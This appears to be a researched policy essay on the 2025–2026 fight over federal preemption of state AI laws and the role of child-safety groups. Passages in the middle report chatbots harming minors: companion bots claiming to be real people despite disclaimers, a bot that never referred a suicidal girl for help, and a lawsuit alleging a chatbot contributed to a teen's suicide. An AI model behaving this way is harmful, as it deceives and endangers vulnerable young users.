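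On May 21, 2025, the day of the coalition's first letter, the judge let most of the case go ahead. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether they were. The judge did decide, for this case, that the app counts as a product where a claim concerns defects in its design, but not where the claim concerns "ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports.

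In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and similar cases from Colorado, New York and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The case settled before any trial on whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive partly blamed legal and regulatory "headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

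Many writers have nonetheless treated the allegation as established. Common Sense Media's assessment did so, and an article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, stated that the chatbot "convinced the boy to kill himself". A sceptical commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, more carefully wrote "if the allegations" are true. Cause is hard to establish in a case like this. The New York Times reported that Setzer had a childhood diagnosis of mild Asperger's, and that his parents sent him to a therapist after he got into trouble at school. His mother said he had never had serious mental-health problems before. The trouble at school could have been a separate cause of his distress, or a result of his use of the chatbot.

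One death, or several, also cannot show how common such harm is. The Institute for Family Studies introduced the December letter with the case of a girl who told a Character.AI chatbot 55 times that she was suicidal and, her parents say, never got a referral to help. It then called sexual grooming by AI companions "not a marginal issue", citing as support that former Google engineers had founded Character.AI and that a well-known venture capital firm had invested in it. Neither fact is evidence of how often grooming happens.

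### How many young people use companions, and what happens to them

When the coalition wrote its first letters, nobody knew how many minors used AI companions, as Fortune (2025) noted that April. Common Sense Media's survey came out in July, after the Senate vote. Of the 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed, 72% had tried an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month, according to MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*. The technology and childhood newsletter After Babel adds that nearly a third found talking to an AI at least as satisfying as talking to a person.

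The 72% figure is hard to reconcile with other surveys. A year earlier, Common Sense Media found that only 15% of teenagers used generative AI to "keep me company", according to Spark & Stitch Institute's *AI Companions Are Talking to Kids—Are We?* The Miami Herald cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers used AI chatbots of any kind. Companion users can hardly outnumber chatbot users, so the surveys probably defined "companion" differently. Even 15% is about one teenager in seven, which is too many to call this use fringe.

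Surveys of use are weak evidence of harm. The teenagers who found an AI at least as satisfying as a person may have drifted from their friends because of it, or may have turned to it because they already had few friends.

Some of the evidence favours AI companions. Common Sense Media acknowledged at least two studies suggesting that they may relieve loneliness, although it thought the claim rested on "shaky ground". It also accepted that a chatbot could let teenagers raise things they were not ready to discuss with anyone they knew, and could help them practise being a good friend. After Babel describes a study of 1,006 Replika users, mostly college students, in which one participant valued "the lack of judgment" and another felt dependent on the app for their mental health. The same feature may well produce both a benefit and a risk. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Companions Are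 Not Your Teen’s Friend*, which is critical of companions, still describes their risks as "not yet well understood". The signers had good evidence that AI companions are unsafe for some children, but much less evidence of how companions affect children in general.

### From harm to state law

The signers thought legislators should not wait for that research, mainly because of social media. "The last decade of social media has shown us what happens when we wait", they wrote on June 27. In The Hill's *The AI law moratorium isn’t dead yet*, James Steyer of Common Sense Media wrote that companies had been allowed to use children as "guinea pigs". After Babel's *Don’t Give Your Child Any AI Companions* calls chatbots the "next uncontrolled mass experiment" on the world's children.

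The analogy to social media is a good argument against delay. Bloomberg Law's *Snap Settles in Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported in January 2026 that the first of thousands of young users' lawsuits against social media companies was only then about to reach a jury in Los Angeles. But the analogy does not show who should act. No moratorium stopped the states from regulating social media in those years, and most of them were also slow. The signers could reply that the states were never entirely free to act, because Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from much of the liability for what users post.

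Their better argument was that Congress had passed no comprehensive protections, so state efforts were needed in the meantime. The Center for Democracy & Technology made this argument in a newsletter, and the December signers' warning to Trump about a gap in accountability rested on the same point. It is persuasive against a moratorium that put nothing in place of state law, but has less force against a strong federal law. Companies offer the same chatbots across the country, and California's rules don't protect a child in a state that never legislates. Congress had also already acted on sexual deepfakes, the harm for which the coalition had its best numbers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the December signers said they had supported, became law in May 2025.

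Steyer argued that states often legislate first. He credited New York with seat-belt laws and Connecticut with smoke-free restaurants, and pointed out that neither kind of law destroyed an industry. These are fair examples of state rules that spread, but he chose only successful ones.

People who accept the evidence of harm can still object to a particular law. The Markup (2025) reported that business groups opposed a California companion bill because it defined companions too loosely and let individuals sue, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, thought the bill would violate the First Amendment. Although CDT opposed the moratorium, it joined the foundation in asking the court in Garcia's case to allow an appeal on users' free-speech rights. These objections would apply equally to a federal law with the same terms.

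The coalition's own sources also give some reason to doubt the remedies that states chose. New York requires companies to tell users that an AI companion is not a person, but Common Sense Media found that chatbots claimed to be real despite on-screen disclaimers. California gives extra protection to users a company knows are minors, but Character.AI relied on users to state their own age. For school deepfakes, Laird and colleagues mostly recommended action by schools, such as clearer harassment policies and help for victims. Only 5% to 8% of the teachers they surveyed said their school had offered victims help getting images removed or going to the police.

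Supporters of the moratorium could add that companies changed their products without any new AI law. Meta did so after bad publicity, and Character.AI announced in October 2025, amid lawsuits and a federal inquiry, that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. In her letter to Moody, Garcia asked for a law requiring AI products "to be safe for children" when they go on the market, which lawsuits and publicity had not given her. She sued eight months after her son died, and Character.AI announced its ban a year later.

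## Why the moratorium fell, and what the letters contributed

The moratorium fell because Marsha Blackburn abandoned her compromise with Ted Cruz on June 30, after a day of pressure from several very different groups, including the child-safety coalition. The coalition's letter probably helped change her mind, but it had less to do with the margin of the vote that followed.

### From June 25 to July 1

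On June 25, Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri signed a letter to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, opposing the moratorium, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were also firmly against it. Most of the 47 Democrats seemed ready to vote to strike it, and if all 47 did, these four Republicans would be just enough for a majority. Cruz therefore had a strong reason to bargain with Blackburn.

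The coalition sent its letter on Friday, June 27, and Blackburn's office published it on her Senate website. The same day, 17 Republican governors asked Thune and the Speaker of the House to remove the provision. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the group, and the signers included Bill Lee of Tennessee, Blackburn's home state.

On Sunday, Blackburn and Cruz announced their compromise, and Blackburn dropped her plan for an amendment to strike the moratorium (Axios, 2025). At 9:55 that evening, Arnold and Bullock published their critique of the compromise's exemptions. Advocacy groups passed the critique to Senate leaders on Monday, according to *Who really won the moratorium fight?* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The coalition's June 30 letter made the same argument. Cantwell's staff included the letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz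 AI Moratorium Amendment*, along with about a dozen other objections from groups as varied as a dockworkers' union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's article in The Verge, reconstructs the rest of Monday. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to the White House, phoned Steve Bannon, the former Trump aide who hosts the *War Room* podcast, and asked for an hour on the show to attack the compromise. After Davis went off air, Bannon promised Blackburn his audience's support if she backed out. By 2 p.m. a tech lobbyist had heard that she would move to strike the moratorium after all. Bannon announced her withdrawal at about 6 p.m., she confirmed it at 8, and an hour later she filed her amendment with Cantwell. The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday.

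### What changed Blackburn's mind

The best evidence for the letter's influence is IAPP's report that it "appears" to have sparked the reversal. IAPP says Blackburn asked Cruz to remove the words about an "undue or disproportionate burden" and walked away when he refused. That fits her own statement, in which she called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most".

Arnold and Bullock had published the problem with those words the night before the coalition raised it. Their legal analysis could show only that Blackburn's exemption was defective, while the coalition could tell her that the people she meant to protect did not want it. Common Sense Media said that day that it had worked closely with the amendment's authors "for years" on children's online safety. Blackburn could hardly present the compromise as a victory for children while the main children's groups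 were asking senators to reject it.

Bannon and Davis also have a strong claim to credit. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 listeners had contacted their senators 9,000 times. That is only about 90 contacts per senator if spread evenly, but a phone call on the day of a vote probably counts for more than a signature on a petition. Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists gave the two men all the credit. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute largely agreed, saying events "basically went down the way" Bannon and Davis described. His organisation had signed the June 30 letter, so he had no obvious reason to play down its effect. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her, but she had good reason to deny his influence, just as he had good reason to exaggerate it.

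Blackburn's wording slightly supports Bannon's side. On Sunday she said the compromise would protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". On Monday, according to Axios, she warned that it could let Big Tech exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Davis had been telling Trump's staff that AI companies would harm children and "cancel conservatives". The change could be a coincidence, but it suggests she had conservative activists in mind by then, as well as parents and musicians.

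The two campaigns also made much the same argument. In a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee circulated, Bannon and Davis complained of a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end legal protections for children and content creators. The coalition's letter is dated but gives no time, so it is unclear from the timing whether it reached Blackburn before Bannon did. When Davis phoned Bannon at 8 a.m., he already thought the compromise was worse than the original. He may have got that idea from Arnold and Bullock or from his own reading.

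According to Axios (2025), Blackburn's two main motives were her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety. Those laws included the ELVIS Act, which Nashville's music industry had championed. Nguyen mentions no call from Nashville on June 30, but Blackburn needed little prompting to defend the state's laws. Her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) mentions Tennessee's "creators and precious children" together and includes praise from the state's attorney general.

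Her hopes for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) better explain why she accepted the compromise than why she abandoned it. She was the lead Republican sponsor of KOSA, and its Senate version would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms from features such as endless scrolling. Transformer, citing Politico, reports that she accepted the deal partly because she thought Cruz would then help to advance KOSA. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that her withdrawal had "frozen whatever momentum was left", and IAPP also thought the bill's chances had fallen sharply. She was risking a bill she had worked on for years, so the objections to the compromise must have weighed heavily with her.

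The governors and about 40 attorneys general (Nguyen counts 37) had written to Congress before the compromise existed, so their letters cannot explain why Blackburn left it, but they made it easier for other Republicans to follow her. They argued for states' rights, and the governors' letter cited child protection as one example, including an Arkansas ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people. Broadband money also mattered. Axios judged that Cruz's decision to tie the moratorium to BEAD had "backfired" because it let opponents warn states that their grants were at risk.

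Trump could perhaps still have saved the compromise, but he never endorsed it in public. Cruz told the Senate that the president had called it "a terrific agreement", and the moratorium's supporters waited until about 3 a.m. for a statement from Trump. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral (*How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban on state*). Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that Republican hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor".

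Transformer noted that Blackburn accepted a moratorium while she believed children and artists were exempt and rejected it once she learned they were not. Child safety was therefore central to the outcome, though it is unclear whose arguments persuaded her. The letter was most useful to Blackburn, the one senator who both held a deciding vote and cared about what it said. There is much less reason to think it influenced Hawley or Paul, who already opposed the moratorium, or the Republicans who changed sides overnight.

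### What the 99–1 vote measured

The final count makes the opposition look much firmer than it was. When the compromise collapsed, Cruz suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which records no names, but she asked for a recorded vote (Axios, 2025). Cruz acknowledged that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" (*The Hill*, quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). He then voted to strike his own provision.

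By Nguyen's count, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul had brought the two sides to 50 votes each, and an amendment fails on a tie. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on and gave the amendment a majority. Nguyen leaves out Johnson, whose vote would have made Collins's unnecessary. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that at around one in the morning "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there". From then on, Republicans who still liked the moratorium could not save it, and voting to keep it would only have given their opponents something to use in the next campaign.

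In a close contest, therefore, the number of senators voting to strike the moratorium would probably have been in the low fifties. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it. He had an interest in saying so, but James Steyer of Common Sense Media also thought the moratorium might have survived only hours earlier, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, but his vote is poor evidence of support for it, since he opposed the whole bill and had just announced his retirement.

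### The polls

The groups also told senators that voters agreed with them. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) describes a poll it ran with the polling firm Echelon Insights. More than four in five voters, and more than three-quarters of Republicans, agreed that advances in AI are exciting but bring risks, and that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The release gives no sample size.

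That wording encourages agreement because it describes the moratorium in its opponents' terms and leaves out the case for it, such as the cost of following fifty sets of rules. A more useful result is that nearly three-quarters of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to help set limits on AI. This supports the coalition's position fairly well. It does not justify Steyer's claim in the same release that "the American people hate the ban", because people can want both levels of government involved without having any view on a clause in a budget bill.

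The Institute for Family Studies, which signed both June letters, later publicised a YouGov poll that found a 3 to 1 margin against preemption. That ratio leaves out people with no opinion, and there may be many of them on such a technical subject. Both polls' sponsors were campaigning against preemption when they released their results. The polls probably reassured Republicans that voting to strike the moratorium was safe, but neither Nguyen nor Transformer mentions them in explaining what happened on June 30.

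### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025 through the annual defence authorization act (NDAA). They met many of the same opponents. UnHerd (2025) lists Bannon, Hawley and Paul alongside Governors Gavin Newsom, Ron DeSantis and Sanders. Congress left preemption out of the final bill in December.

This was the coalition's second success, but it is weaker evidence of the letters' influence than the first. Because the defence bill was not a reconciliation bill, Democrats could have filibustered it without Blackburn's help. The groups that wrote on November 19 therefore did not need to change any Republican's mind.

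The coalition had no such advantage at the White House. Its December 5 letter asked Trump not to sign an order against state AI laws, but he signed Executive Order 14365 six days later. The order requires the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over once a state has paid for its networks. This revived the link between broadband money and AI law that the Senate had removed in July. Steyer called the order "an outrageous betrayal of the states" in Common Sense Media's *Comment on Executive Order, “Ensuring A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

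The order told White House advisers to draft a federal law preempting state AI laws, but not to propose preempting state protections for children. That was its only exemption for child safety, and it did not cover the sections on lawsuits and broadband money. New York therefore could not rely on the order to stop the task force from challenging its law on AI companions, although the administration might have been reluctant to sue over a duty to refer suicidal users for help. The exemption was a small part of what the December signers wanted.

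An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC pointed out within days of the signing. The order left the final decision to the courts and Congress, but it could still put pressure on states. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Colorado's law dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, not with children, and its legislators had other reasons to revise it. But this still supports the coalition's 2025 warning that the threat of litigation could weaken state laws that might have survived in court.

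### Preemption in exchange for child protection

In a framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI. By June it was offering child-safety advocates something in return. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that would block state AI regulation for three years and enact KOSA, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn was leading work on the text.

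Her role is consistent with what she said in 2025, though it looks like a reversal. She had objected to blocking the states "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act", but never said that she opposed preemption in principle. The proposed trade would have given her federal laws that nobody had promised in the 2025 bill, along with protection for musicians.

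The groups that had opposed the moratorium together differed over the offer, though they did not openly split. Some were negotiating over what they would get in return for preemption, while others doubted that they should accept it. The Daily Signal's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* reports that pro-family groups were pressing for more child-safety measures in the package, which two sources said would include only "narrow" preemption. One conservative leader had reservations about what the compromise might give away. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that advocates for children's online safety were uncomfortable with preempting state laws.

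The advocates had good reason to be wary. House Republicans released their own version of KOSA that month without the duty to take reasonable steps against harm, which Blackburn considered essential. Under such a trade, the states could lose their powers in return for a federal law much weaker than the one the groups had campaigned for. State legislators objected as well. In *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from Sen. Michael Moore's office, Moore called another preemption bill the fourth such attempt "in just over a year". By late November, none of these efforts had produced a law.

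Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold only very large models reach. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on those developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state protections for minors, generally applicable law, or rules for the companies that deploy AI and the people who use it. State laws on AI companions would probably survive, since they protect minors and mostly regulate companies that offer chatbots to the public.

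The bill comes close to testing a prediction that Transformer made after the 2025 vote, that the moratorium would have passed if it had covered only laws on extreme risks. An example is California's SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models that Newsom vetoed in 2024. If Transformer was right, exempting children's laws should break up the coalition, because groups that care only about children would have little left to oppose. Some of the anti-trafficking and family organisations seem likely to drop out, but Encode, which works on AI policy in general, is less likely to. In its July 2025 letter, the coalition also asked for risk-based audits and testing before release, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from requiring at least part of that.

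On November 19, 2026, Trahan published an outline that changed the bill to floor preemption, which would leave stronger state laws in place. The December 2025 signers had asked Trump for something close to this. But Democrats had just won control of the House, so the election may explain the change better than anything the groups did.

A floor does little for companies that want a single set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA, using its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, a more realistic measure of the patchwork than the number of bills proposed.

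Trahan has not released the full text, and much will depend on who decides whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. A state might, for example, require fewer but stricter audits. If courts decide, companies could challenge state laws one at a time, as the coalition feared they would under the Blackburn–Cruz amendment.
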